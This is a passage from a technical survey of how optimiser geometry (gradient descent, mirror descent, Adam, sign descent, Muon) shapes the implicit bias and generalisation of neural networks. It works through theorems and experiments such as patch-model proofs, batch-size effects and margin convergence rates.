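### When gradient descent amounts to mirror descent

Li and colleagues showed in 2022 that this equivalence extends to any commuting parameterisation. A parameterisation expresses the model's effective weights w as a function of the trained parameters θ. It is commuting if, for every pair of effective weights, increasing one along its gradient in θ and then the other along its own gradient always gives the same result as doing so in the opposite order. Gradient flow on θ is then equivalent to mirror flow on w. Diagonal networks meet this condition because each effective weight has its own u and v.

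The order of updates matters once effective weights share a parameter. A linear network with two inputs and one hidden unit has effective weights w₁ = ab₁ and w₂ = ab₂. Starting from a = 1 and b₁ = b₂ = 0, following the gradient of w₁ for one unit of time and then that of w₂ for another gives w = (2.80, 4.32), while the opposite order gives (4.32, 2.80). The first update increases a, and the larger a amplifies the second update. Mirror flow on w cannot produce this difference because it adds up the updates on the transformed weights, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

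Units throughout ordinary deep networks share parameters in this way, so the equivalence does not generally hold for these networks. On a particular dataset, gradient descent might still reach the same solution as some mirror descent on the effective weights. But there is no single potential that one could derive from the architecture and insert into Akhtiamov and Hassibi's formula.

### A bias that no norm describes

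Razin and Cohen proved in 2020 that the bias of a deep model need not be the minimisation of any norm. They considered a 2 × 2 matrix whose top right and bottom left entries are 1, whose bottom right entry is 0, and whose top left entry, x, is missing. The determinant of the completed matrix is x·0 − 1·1 = −1 for every value of x.

Every norm of the completed matrix grows without limit as x goes to plus or minus infinity, so a model that minimised a norm would choose a finite x, which is 0 for the most common norms. Razin and Cohen studied gradient flow on a product of two or more matrices, with squared loss and balanced starting weights. In this setting, the singular values of the product slow down as they approach zero and never reach it, much like the small weights of a diagonal network. The determinant therefore keeps its initial sign, which is positive for about half of all random starts.

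A positive determinant forces x to grow. When the two entries with target 1 have reached 0.9 and the entry with target 0 has fallen to 0.1, x must exceed 0.81/0.1 = 8.1. With errors of 0.01 instead of 0.1, x must exceed 98. As the loss goes to zero, x and every norm of the matrix go to infinity. The matrix also gets closer to rank one in relative terms, because x dominates the other entries. Razin and Cohen suggested that a preference for low rank describes this behaviour better than a preference for a small norm.

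If the product goes to infinity, the norms of some of its factors do too, even though moderate weights would fit the data exactly. Training therefore does not end near the interpolating solution closest to the start, whereas in the theory of Azizan and colleagues it does. This does not contradict their theorems, which assume a start close to a solution. In this example, a surface of zero determinant separates the starting weights from every solution, and gradient flow cannot cross it.

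The choice of potential may still affect the outcome. The proof relies on gradient flow preserving a balance between layers, and other potentials preserve different balances. Under another potential, the determinant might change sign and x might stay finite, in which case the optimiser would make a large difference. The example rules out one way of describing the bias of a deep network, but it doesn't show how much that bias varies between optimisers.

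### What this view denies

Few supporters of the third view claim that optimisers are interchangeable. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 11 gradient-based methods and two others on a single network, VGG13. With every method, the network generalised far better than a linear model. The paper takes this as a sign that good generalisation comes mainly from the loss function's geometry and not from the choice of optimiser alone, but it also calls the differences between optimisers undeniable.

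The disagreement with the first view is therefore partly about what counts as a large effect. The gap between a typical neural network and a linear model can be much wider than the gap between two optimisers, but practitioners usually choose between networks that all work. The optimiser was not a minor influence in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Sun and colleagues. Changing the architecture while keeping SGD moved test accuracy by up to 3.8 points, not much more than the 3.2 points from changing the potential. For RegNetX-200MF, the worst potential gave about 50% more errors than the best.

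The third view's objection to norms on the weights is stronger, because the effect of these norms on the learned function depends on the architecture. Given this dependence, the second claim, that the best optimiser is the one whose geometry matches the data, can hold only if the match takes the architecture into account. A potential that produces sparse weights in a convolutional network may not produce a function that relies on few image features, so its poor accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not evidence that images lack sparse structure.

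## Do small networks provably generalise differently under different optimisers?

The volume results concern random draws, so they don't show how far two particular optimisers can differ. Theorists have answered this for some two-layer networks by following training step by step. In *Understanding the Generalization of Adam in Learning Neural Networks with Proper Regularization*, Zou, Cao and colleagues (2021) proved that Adam and gradient descent can start from the same weights and fit every training example, yet end with test errors near 1/2 for Adam and near zero for gradient descent.

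### A signal patch and a noise patch

Each input in their data model consists of two patches in random order, like two regions of an image. Each patch is a vector of d numbers. One contains only the signal yv, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and v = (1, 0, …, 0). The other contains noise, with normally distributed numbers of standard deviation σ in s randomly chosen coordinates and zeros in most of the others. The first coordinate of this noise patch is −αy, where α is between 0 and 1, so it holds a weaker copy of the signal with the wrong sign. In a photograph, this could be a background object that belongs to the other class.

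Adding the two patches would give something close to a Gaussian mixture. The class means would differ only in the first coordinate, as in Akhtiamov and Hassibi's Model 2, and the other coordinates would contain only noise. But here each example's noise occupies its own small set of coordinates, the informative coordinate has no random noise, and the network processes the patches separately.

The network has m filters for each class, and each filter w is a vector of d weights. The score of a class is the sum of max(0, w·x)^q over its filters and both patches x, with q at least 3. Suppose class +1 has the single filter v and class −1 the single filter −v. Leaving aside ties, the correct class then always scores 1 and the wrong class α^q, so the network makes no errors. If both filters are reversed, the scores swap and every answer is wrong.

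The theorem requires very sparse noise, with s of order √d/n² for n training examples. Two noise patches then share s²/d random coordinates on average. The expected total over all n²/2 pairs of examples is about 1/(2n²), so almost certainly no two examples share any. Since s must be at least 1, d must be at least of order n⁴, which is 1.6 billion for 200 examples. Up to logarithmic factors, σ and α are both 1/√s, which makes the noise patch slightly shorter than the signal.

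The experiment by Zou and colleagues was much smaller, with n = 200, d = 1000, s = 100, σ = 0.1, α = 0.2 and q = 3. Pairs of noise patches shared about ten coordinates, so the theorem does not strictly cover the experiment. Both optimisers reached zero training error, but on 10,000 new examples gradient descent made no errors and Adam misclassified 88.4%.

### How Adam comes to fit the noise

The proof tracks a filter's response to the signal, w·v, and to the noise ξ in one training example, w·ξ. It starts with sign descent, because Adam behaves much like it when steps are small, and then extends the argument to Adam.

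Sign descent moves every weight by the step size η. The signal has one non-zero coordinate, so the response to it grows by η. The noise ξ has 100 non-zero coordinates, and all 100 corresponding weights move in the direction that increases the response. The response to the noise therefore grows by η times the sum of the absolute values of ξ's entries, or about 8η.

Gradient descent depends on squared lengths instead, and these are about 1 for both patches. But the signal is the same in every example, so about 100 examples push a filter towards it, while each example's noise gets a push from only that example. The table gives the growth rates when both responses start at the same value, with the rate for the signal set to 1.

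| Optimiser | Signal | Noise in one example |
|---|---|---|
| Sign descent | 1 | 8 |
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.01 |

Gradient descent then widens the difference. With q = 3, each response grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so the larger response grows faster. By the time the signal response has become large, the noise response has grown by only about 1%.

Under sign descent, the large noise response also reverses what the filter learns about the signal. The signal patch pushes the filter's first weight in the right direction, while the entry −αy in the noise patch pushes it in the wrong direction. Each push grows with the square of the response to its patch. Within one example, the wrong push is stronger once the noise response exceeds 1/√α times the signal response, or about 2.2 times for α = 0.2. When the wrong pushes are stronger in total across the training set, sign descent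 moves the first weight by η in the wrong direction at every step.

The network then fits the training examples through their noise patches. A new example has noise in other coordinates, where the filters have learned nothing useful, and the first weight has the wrong sign or is close to zero. The test error is therefore at least about 1/2.

Without the wrong-signed entry, nothing pushes the first weight the wrong way. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*, left that entry out and assumed much stronger noise. They proved that sign descent on a small transformer quickly brings the training loss close to zero by memorising noise, while the test loss stays above a constant. The test loss can be high even when few answers are wrong, and they found that the share of wrong answers depends on the size of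 the starting weights. They compared sign descent with gradient descent only in experiments. On noisy MNIST images, gradient descent had the lower test loss at every noise level.

The theorem by Zou and colleagues also holds with weight decay, which would remove the difference between Adam and gradient descent in a linear model. A convex loss with any positive ℓ2 penalty has a single minimum, so both optimisers reach nearly the same test error if training succeeds. In the two-layer network, weight decay has little effect until the filters rely on either the signal or the noise, and afterwards it preserves that reliance. The result therefore proves the first claim for one nonlinear, overparameterised network.

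### Small batches remove the failure

Zou and colleagues analysed training on the full dataset at every step, whereas practitioners use small batches. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same data and network but varies the batch size B. If B is a fixed share of the n training examples, Adam's test error is still at least about 1/2. If an epoch contains enough batches, Adam fits the training data and its test error is close to zero. The number of batches per epoch, n/B, must be at least of order log(1/ε), where ε is Adam's stability constant. For ε = 10⁻⁸, this logarithm is about 18.

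If the 200 examples above are split into batches of 10, an epoch has 20 steps. Every batch contains the signal, so the response to it grows by about 20η per epoch. Each example's noise appears in only one batch, which raises the response to that noise by about 8η. In the other 19 steps, the loss has no gradient for the weights on those noise coordinates. Once the example's contribution to Adam's running averages has faded, only weight decay acts on these weights. Adam's normalisation turns even a tiny weight-decay gradient into a nearly full-sized step towards zero, which erases the memorised noise. Twenty full-batch steps would have raised the noise response by 160η.

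On these data, Adam therefore does badly only with large batches. The 2021 theorem was meant to explain why Adam often has a higher test error than SGD on images, and this result weakens that explanation. Training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, for example, takes 391 steps per epoch, which is probably well within the small-batch regime.

Batch size can also change Adam's solution in linear models. On some of the datasets in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Adam approaches the maximum ℓ2 margin when it processes one example at a time. Sign descent with momentum, however, keeps its ℓ∞ bias at any batch size if the momentum is high enough.

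### How much weight decay each version tolerates

The small-batch result needs some weight decay, but too much prevents training. Standard Adam adds the weight-decay gradient λw to the loss gradient before normalising. If the starting weights have size σ₀, the weight-decay gradient is of order λσ₀ and the loss gradient is of order σ₀^(q−1). When λ is much larger than σ₀^(q−2), weight decay determines the direction of every step and the network never learns. With σ₀ = 0.01 and q = 3, this happens once λ is well above 0.01.

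AdamW, a common variant, shrinks the weights separately from the normalised step. Tang and colleagues proved that it can use a much larger λ, up to a constant that does not depend on σ₀. But its weight decay is too weak to erase noise within an epoch, so the response to the signal can outgrow the response to noise only because the signal appears in more batches. In each epoch, the response to the signal grows by about ηn/B, and the response to one example's noise grows by about ηsσ, or 10η in the worked example. AdamW's test error is at least about 1/2 when n/B is far below sσ, and close to zero when n/B is far above both sσ and √n.

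Tang and colleagues tested these predictions with VGG16 and ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They used λ = 0.0005 for Adam and 0.01 for AdamW, and picked the best of three learning rates. For both optimisers, test error rose sharply once the batch size passed a threshold. At a batch size of 16, Adam's test error jumped when λ exceeded 0.05, while AdamW's changed little up to λ = 0.5.

These results fit the theory but do not confirm the mechanism in deep networks. The largest learning rate Tang and colleagues tried was 0.0005, and large batches often need higher rates, so some large-batch runs may simply have trained too little. The main experiments also did not include SGD, so they don't show whether optimisers begin to generalise differently as batches grow. Tang and colleagues acknowledged that some modern vision networks do well with large batches, contrary to their prediction.

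### Three clusters on which sign descent wins

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved a result in which the other optimiser generalises better. Their data form three Gaussian clusters in a plane. Class +1 has two clusters, one above and one below the horizontal axis, and class −1 has a single cluster on the axis to the left. The best boundary bends around the single cluster. They train only the first layer of a two-layer ReLU network.

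A unit that starts slightly above the horizontal axis responds a little more to the upper cluster than to the lower, so its gradient has a small vertical part. This part is too small to matter under gradient descent, and every unit turns towards the horizontal axis. The network then predicts sign(x₁), which has a straight vertical boundary. Sign descent makes the vertical part of the step as large as the horizontal part. The units that push the output towards class +1 therefore settle along the two diagonals, while those that push it towards class −1 still point left. With very many units, the prediction becomes sign(3x₁ + |x₂|), which has a bent boundary.

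Theorem 3 states that the bent boundary has strictly lower test error under certain conditions on the clusters. For one of the paper's examples, with clusters at (0.225, ±0.3) and (−0.375, 0) and noise of strength 0.1, a calculation shows that the straight boundary misclassifies about 0.62% of new points and the bent one about 0.07%. The difference of 0.55 percentage points matches the gap measured in the paper between gradient descent and Adam.

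This is a large reduction in errors but a small change in accuracy, and the theorem differs from the linear result more than it appears to. It assumes infinitely many training examples, so the network is not overparameterised and the optimisers are not choosing between interpolating solutions. It also uses a loss that rewards higher scores without limit, so examples never lose influence. The same difference appeared, however, in experiments with the logistic loss on finite samples. With 5,000 examples and 1,000 units, Adam's test accuracy was 0.32 percentage points higher. Adam's decision boundary bent less with batches of 50 than with the full dataset, so here too small batches made Adam behave more like gradient descent.

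Their larger gaps come from tests on a changed distribution. In one experiment, the colour of a patch in the corner of MNIST images matched the label during training and was reversed in the test. Adam reached 86% accuracy and SGD 66.6%. This test measures reliance on a misleading cue rather than the generalisation error defined at the start.

### Whether the winner reverses when the data change

Together, these theorems show that neither optimiser is always better for two-layer networks. Gradient descent generalises better on the sparse signal with full-batch training, and sign descent generalises better on the three clusters. This supports the second claim, but the comparison isn't controlled. The network, the loss and the amount of training data differ as well as the distribution, whereas Akhtiamov and Hassibi changed only the distribution.

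The growth rates from the patch model suggest how a reversal might occur within a single network. In one example, the signal is spread over 10,000 coordinates with entries of 0.01, so its length is still 1, and each noise patch has a single entry of size 20. Per step, sign descent raises the signal response by 100η and the noise response by 20η. For gradient descent with 200 examples, the signal's rate is proportional to 1/2 and the noise's to 400/200 = 2, and the noise response also starts larger. Sign descent would then learn the signal first, and gradient descent would memorise the noise. This calculation is rough, but a theorem in *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) supports the part about gradient descent. It proves that gradient descent on a two-layer convolutional network memorises noise when the signal is weak enough relative to the noise. The test loss then stays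 above a constant, and so does the test error if the starting weights meet a further condition.

Sign descent learns a pattern at a speed given by the sum of the absolute values of the pattern's entries, which favours patterns spread over many coordinates. A signal in one coordinate is therefore a poor match for ℓ∞ geometry in this network, as it is in linear models. However, none of these theorems compares different mirror descent potentials. Under an ℓp potential, the speed would also depend on the current size of each weight, so the same calculation would need a new proof.

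Label noise gives another example of a match between optimiser and data. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025), in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness*, studied overparameterised models whose training labels change randomly from step to step. The noise keeps the weights drifting among solutions long after the loss has become small. SGD drifts towards solutions with a small sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, while Adam drifts towards solutions with a small sum of the square roots of those entries.

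In the diagonal linear network from the previous section, with inputs of equal variance, the smallest value of each quantity for given effective weights wᵢ is proportional to the sum of |wᵢ| for SGD and the sum of √|wᵢ| for Adam. The weights (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2) both give 1 under the first sum, but they give 1 and 1.41 under the second, so Adam is biased towards the sparse solution. In experiments, Adam needed less data than SGD to recover sparse weights, but it had no advantage in deep matrix factorisation, where the true matrix has low rank rather than sparse weights. The proofs cover only what each optimiser minimises, so the evidence on test performance is experimental.

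The clearest reversal in a single nonlinear network is also experimental. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) brightened one pixel in every MNIST training image, at a position that revealed the digit, and tested on images without this change. SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon when the pixel was faint, but lower accuracy when it was bright. They attribute this to SGD learning the stronger feature first, which is the digit when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, whereas Muon learns both at once. Only the pixel's brightness changed, so the data caused the reversal. But the test images came from a different distribution than the training images, and the comparison used each optimiser's peak accuracy during training. Their theory covers only deep linear networks and a simplified form of attention.

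## Can measured accuracy gaps be attributed to the geometry?

In the brightened-pixel experiment, the potential that did best depended on the data. On CIFAR-10, the best potential also differs between published experiments on different networks. Azizan and colleagues found that ResNet-18 did best with ℓ10 and worst with ℓ1. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* reports that, on VGG-16, hypentropy, an ℓ1-like potential, gave the highest accuracy. Since both experiments used the same dataset, the match between the potential and the images can't by itself explain both rankings.

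### An ℓ1-like winner on VGG-16

Jacobs and Montúfar compared gradient descent to hypentropy and a smoothed ℓ10 potential by training VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, for 1,000 epochs with batches of 100 images. They used no momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation (which rescales each unit's activity during training). They started the weights at the standard scale, which they describe as lazy.

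They tried learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 for every potential. They also tried four values of the rounding parameter λ, between 0.00001 and 1, for hypentropy and ℓ10. The table gives the best validation accuracy for each potential, averaged over three runs. Gradient descent and ℓ10 diverged at a learning rate of 0.2, so the last column gives the number of settings at which training could succeed.

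| Potential | Validation accuracy (%) | Usable settings |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 81.26 ± 0.15 | 1 |
| Smoothed ℓ10 | 81.26 ± 0.12 | at most 4 |
| Hypentropy | 81.96 ± 0.41 | at most 8 |

Hypentropy leads by 0.70 points, but its result is the best of up to eight averages, while gradient descent's is its only one. If the ± values are standard deviations across runs, hypentropy's average has a standard error of about 0.24 points. With that much noise, the best of eight equally good settings would on average look about 0.34 points better than it is. Selection could therefore account for about half of the lead. The learning rate could account for some of the rest, because hypentropy's best runs may have used a rate of 0.2, which gradient descent could not use.

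The geometry had a clearer effect on the weights than on accuracy. In the first layer, hypentropy produced sparser weights than gradient descent, and ℓ10 produced denser ones. When Jacobs and Montúfar removed the smallest weights from each layer, the hypentropy network lost less accuracy than the gradient descent network, and the ℓ10 network lost more. The last layer's weights looked similar under all three potentials, which Jacobs and Montúfar attributed to the starting scale.

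### Why the rankings might disagree

Architecture alone doesn't explain the disagreement. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, VGG-11, a smaller relative of VGG-16, did 2 points worse with p = 1.1 than with SGD. Jacobs and Montúfar cite work in which a hypentropy-based optimiser improved accuracy on networks that, like ResNet-18, have skip connections and normalisation.

The two ℓ1-like potentials also differ. Mirror flow divides each weight's gradient by the potential's curvature, so under ℓ1.1 a weight of 1 moves about 500 times as fast as a weight of 0.001 with the same gradient. Jacobs and Montúfar first rescaled the weights by the width of their layer, which makes a typical starting weight about 1. For hypentropy, this ratio is about 300 when λ is 0.00001, 10 when λ is 0.01, and 1.4 when λ is 1. Hypentropy, the best potential on VGG-16, could therefore have been almost as extreme as ℓ1.1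 or close to Euclidean, depending on which λ performed best.

The starting weights had different scales too. Azizan and colleagues drew every weight in ResNet-18 from a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. The standard scale for VGG-16 gives standard deviations of about 0.27 in the first layer and 0.02 in the widest convolutional layers. Every potential in these experiments except the quadratic one treats large and small weights differently, so changing the starting scale also changes the potential's effect.

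Azizan and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the network fit the training images, whereas Jacobs and Montúfar trained for 1,000 epochs and picked the best of several optimiser settings. Because the experiments differed in so many ways, the disagreement between the ResNet-18 and VGG-16 results can't be traced to any one difference.

### How long the predicted solutions take to reach

Even in a well-controlled comparison, the theory can explain an accuracy gap only if training gets close enough to the solutions the theory predicts. Sun and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers trained by mirror descent with a fixed step size, the Bregman divergence from the maximum-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as 1/(log t)^(p−1), where t is the number of steps.

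A run of 400 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 takes 156,400 steps. The table shows the total number of steps it would take to halve the bound.

| p | Bound is proportional to | Total steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1/(log t)^0.1 | more than 10^5000 |
| 2 | 1/log t | 24 billion |
| 3 | 1/(log t)² | 22 million |
| 10 | 1/(log t)⁹ | 410,000 |

For gradient descent, 24 billion steps is about 63 million epochs. The table gives upper bounds on the error, and each row uses a different divergence, so it doesn't show that ℓ10 gets closer to its limit than ℓ2 in practice.

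A bias can be visible long before training converges. Sun and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 15 random points in 100 dimensions for a million steps and rescaled them to have the same margin. The classifier trained by mirror descent with p = 1.1 had an ℓ1.1 norm of 5.48, compared with 6.16 for gradient descent and 9.03 for p = 10. But mirror descent with a different power of the same norm, which has the same limit, reached 5.14, so the p = 1.1 classifier's norm was still at least 6% above the minimum after a million steps.

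Deep networks approach their limits even more slowly, because their weights grow more slowly. Jacobs and Montúfar proved that the size of the weights in an L-layer homogeneous network grows like (log t)^(1/L) under gradient flow and hypentropy. For the weights to double, log t must therefore grow by a factor of about 2^L. In a three-layer network, the weights at time 10⁴ double in size by around time 10³². With 16 layers, log t has to grow by a factor of about 65,536.

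This matters for potentials that change shape with scale, since hypentropy resembles the ℓ1 norm only when the weights are large compared with √λ. For a network with n weights, Lemma 4.10 gives a time after which the potential matches its limiting norm to within a constant factor. It is of order

exp((√λ · n)^L) for hypentropy and exp((pλn/2)^(L/p)) for smoothed ℓp.

The proof shows that this much time is enough, but not that it is necessary. For the two-layer student network from the teacher experiment, which has 300 weights, the formula for hypentropy gives e^9000, or about 10^3900, when λ = 0.1. With λ = 1/n², as Jacobs and Montúfar suggest, the exponent is 1 and the delay disappears.

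In practice the bias appeared much sooner. In the teacher experiment, hypentropy's ℓ1 margin was 18 times that of gradient descent by the time the loss fell below 10⁻⁵⁰. Reaching that loss without the growing step sizes would have taken very roughly 10⁴⁷ units of time. Jacobs and Montúfar also trained the student with a fixed learning rate, as in an ordinary run. The table compares the resulting margins with those from the runs with growing step sizes, measuring each margin in the norm of its potential.

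| Potential | λ | Epochs | Share of the accelerated run's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypentropy | 1 | 10,000 | 28% |
| Hypentropy | 0.01 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Smoothed ℓ3 | 10 | 1,000 | 46% |
| Smoothed ℓ3 | 10 | 10,000 | 69% |
| Smoothed ℓ3 | 10 | 100,000 | 79% |
| Smoothed ℓ3 | 1 | 10,000 | 81% |

Even the 28% in the first row is about five times the ℓ1 margin that gradient descent reached in its accelerated run. After 100,000 epochs under smoothed ℓ3 with λ = 10, however, the learned weights still looked like those from gradient descent. A finite run can therefore show a strong bias or almost none, depending on λ, even though the limiting norm is the same.

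### Small batches and approximations change the bias

Most of the margin theorems assume gradients computed on the full training set. Li, Tang and Zou (2026) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* that without momentum, steepest descent is guaranteed to classify separable data correctly only if every step uses the full training set.

Their counterexample for sign descent needs only two training points, for instance (1, −0.1) in class 1 and (0.1, −1) in class 2. Let v be the weight vector of class 1 minus that of class 2, so v·x should be positive for the first point and negative for the second. Starting from zero, the first full-batch step moves v along (1, 1), which classifies both points correctly, with scores of 0.9 and −0.9 times the size of the step.

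If each step uses a single example, the first point moves v along (1, −1) and the second moves it along (−1, 1). So v stays a multiple of (1, −1), which gives both points the same score. The two points are therefore never both strictly on the correct side, whatever the step sizes or the order of the examples. This happens because the sign operation gives the entries 0.1 and 1 the same magnitude.

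Momentum helps by averaging gradients from several batches before the optimiser takes the sign. With m batches per epoch, a momentum coefficient β and inputs whose ℓ1 norm is at most R, the guaranteed margin is

γ − 2(1 − β)m(m² − 1)R,

where γ is the maximum margin. Since γ is at most 2R, the guarantee says nothing unless 1 − β is below 1/(m(m² − 1)). With 10 batches, β must be above 0.999. With 391 batches, it must be within about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, whereas Muon's default is 0.95. The requirement may be too strict, because in simulations with 10 batches per epoch, β = 0.99 was enough to bring training close to the full-batch solution.

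Small batches can also remove the difference between two geometries. In a linear classifier, the gradient from a single example is a matrix with only one non-zero singular value. Spectral descent sets that value to one, which is the same as dividing the matrix by its Euclidean length. With one example per step and no momentum, spectral descent is therefore identical to normalised SGD.

Li and colleagues saw a related effect in a two-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images. With small batches, the spectral margin collapsed, and increasing the momentum gradually restored it. They measured margins in this experiment, not test accuracy. Ordinary SGD is less sensitive to small batches, because with small enough steps it still approaches the maximum Euclidean margin on separable linear data.

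Muon's approximations also complicate the attribution, because Wu and colleagues prove that on linear problems they eventually make its bias Euclidean. Muon divides the gradient matrix by its length plus a stability constant ε, then applies a polynomial five times to push the singular values towards one. Once the gradient is much smaller than ε, the division leaves all singular values close to zero. The polynomial is almost linear there, so it multiplies them all by the same factor and the update becomes a gradient descent step.

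With the default settings, this phase starts very late. Each round of the polynomial multiplies singular values near zero by 3.4445, so five rounds multiply them by about 485. The update is close to linear only if the singular values are well below 1/485 after the division. For ε = 10⁻⁷, this requires a gradient length well below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. Gradients are unlikely to become that small in ordinary training, so the Euclidean limit probably has little bearing on Muon's measured accuracy.

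Before that phase, Muon isn't exactly spectral either. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries in the ratio 2 to 1. The Euclidean solution keeps this ratio, while the spectral solution has equal entries. When ε is negligible, five rounds of the polynomial turn the larger entry into about 0.69 and the smaller into about 1.11, a ratio of 0.62. Wu and colleagues recovered the spectral solution by using a simpler polynomial and increasing the number of rounds during training, reaching 63 by step 300,000.

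### Finite steps limit the curvature

Most margin theorems for deep networks also assume infinitely small steps. With a finite step size η, gradient descent on the loss ½Sw², which has curvature S, multiplies w by 1 − ηS at each step, so w oscillates with growing size if S is above 2/η. In many deep networks, full-batch gradient descent raises the largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, to about 2/η and then keeps it near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

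Wang and Garg (2026), in *Mirror Descent at the Edge of Stability*, found the same behaviour in mirror descent when they measured the curvature of the loss relative to that of the potential. They call the largest value of this relative curvature the mirror sharpness. They trained a convolutional network with hypentropy and a vision transformer with ℓp potentials on part of CIFAR-10, using full batches and squared loss. In both networks, the mirror sharpness settled just above 2/η.

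The limit depends on the potential and the size of the weights. Suppose the loss has curvature 100 along one weight and the step size η is 1/80, so 2/η is 160. The table gives the relative curvature, 100 divided by (p−1)|w|^(p−2).

| p | Weight of 0.01 | Weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 50 |

Gradient descent can stay at either weight. With p = 1.5, training is unstable at the large weight, and with p = 3 it is unstable at the small one. The same step size therefore rules out different solutions under different potentials, regardless of their margins. If two potentials lead to different accuracies, this curvature limit could be the cause, and changing the step size could change which potential is more accurate.

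Wang and Garg studied curvature and did not try to explain test accuracy. They showed that the usual explanation of why sharpness stops rising under gradient descent can fail for other potentials, although the condition it depends on was met in their network experiments.

### A different end point or only a different pace

Optimisers can also differ in test error because one is further along when training stops. *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (Sabanayagam and Lucey, 2026) separates the two possibilities by training products of matrices to reproduce a target matrix. If the training data include every entry of the target, only one product has zero loss, so any difference between optimisers must disappear once they fit the data.

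The differences can be large before training ends. One example is a product of two matrices trained to match a target with a strong component of size 1 and a weak one of size 0.1. Both components of the product start at 0.0001, and the matrices start balanced and aligned with the target. Under gradient flow, a component σ with target μ grows at the rate 2σ(μ − σ). Under an idealised Muon, √σ grows at a constant rate of 1. The table gives the time each component takes to reach half its target.

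| Component | Gradient descent | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (target 1) | 4.6 | 0.70 |
| Weak (target 0.1) | 34.5 | 0.21 |

Gradient descent stopped at time 10 has learned the strong component and almost none of the weak one. Muon learns the weak component first. If the weak component is useful, Muon has lower test error for as long as gradient descent lacks it. If the weak component is noise, stopping gradient descent early is better. Which optimiser does better therefore depends on the data, as in the second claim, even though both reach the same end point.

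When some entries of the target are missing, many products fit the data and the end points can differ too. Sabanayagam and Lucey report that the differences between optimisers persist in these problems.

The pace of training probably matters in practice too. In Sun and colleagues' MNIST experiments, normalising the steps removed most of the gap between p = 1.5 and p = 2.5.

### The debate over adaptive methods

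Researchers have argued about such gaps since at least 2017, mainly over adaptive methods, which scale each weight's step using its past gradients. In *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) constructed a linearly separable problem on which gradient descent and SGD make no test errors, while Adam and two related methods have test error rates arbitrarily close to one half. They also found that adaptive methods generalised worse than SGD on several deep networks, often significantly, even when the adaptive methods fit the training data better.

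*Dissecting Adam* (2017) questions whether adaptivity caused the constructed failure, since all the popular adaptive methods also take steps that depend heavily on the signs of the gradients. The paper describes an adaptive method without this sign dependence, whose first step is the same as a gradient descent step, and argues that the failure does not extend to it. On this reading, the failure comes from something close to ℓ∞ geometry.

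*Closing the Generalization Gap of Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2018) offered an explanation based on learning rates. Practitioners usually give adaptive methods a much smaller base learning rate than SGD and then reduce both rates during training. For example, if SGD starts at 0.1 and Adam at 0.001, three tenfold cuts leave Adam at 0.000001, where it makes little further progress. The paper's proposed method, which lies between Adam and SGD with momentum, can use a larger base rate.

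Later work found that the gap depends heavily on tuning. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, showed that changing the range of settings searched can reverse the ranking of optimisers. When they tuned all the settings, including Adam's stability constant, adaptive methods never did worse than SGD with momentum. This makes sense because Adam can behave like SGD. When the stability constant is much larger than the typical gradient, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number.

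When a fairly tuned Adam matches SGD, the accuracies alone therefore can't show whether ℓ∞ geometry is harmless on that task or tuning has moved Adam towards Euclidean geometry. Without fair tuning, an accuracy gap may show only that one optimiser had better settings.

Recent controlled comparisons have found modest differences. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tuned ten optimisers separately on language models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, including Muon, reached a given loss about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only 1.1 times as fast on the largest. Rankings could flip late in training as the learning rate fell. In the last-layer experiment by Kim and colleagues, perplexities differed by less than 0.3%. Sabanayagam and Lucey cite another 2026 comparison, on matrix factorisation, in which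 Muon's relative performance depended on the problem and the tuning.

### Why language-model training is weak evidence

Most comparisons of Adam and Muon come from language models that see each piece of training text about once. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 24 billion tokens for a model with 1.2 billion parameters, so training examples far outnumber weights. As in the last-layer experiment, the model cannot fit every example, so there are no interpolating solutions for the optimiser to reach.

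In single-pass training, each new batch is text the model has not seen before, so the training loss on a batch, measured before the update, estimates the test loss. An optimiser that lowers the training loss faster therefore also lowers the test loss faster, even if it has no bias towards solutions that generalise better. Muon's advantage over AdamW in these experiments is mainly evidence that it trains faster. Two language models with the same loss may still have learned different things, but comparing their losses would not show that difference.

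## What an analysis or experiment would need to settle the question

Published comparisons on images and text change too many things at once to isolate the effect of the potential. Better evidence could come from calculating a nonlinear network's test error under different potentials, or from an experiment that varies only the potential and the data. In 2025, Varma and Hassibi still called it an open problem how generalisation depends on the potential, the data and the architecture.

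### Where the linear proof stops

The linear result relies on the CGMT, which requires that the random matrix G appear only in the product uᵀGw and that the rest of the objective be convex in w and concave in u. *A Precise Performance Analysis of Learning with Random Features* (2020) notes that the rest of the objective must also be independent of G.

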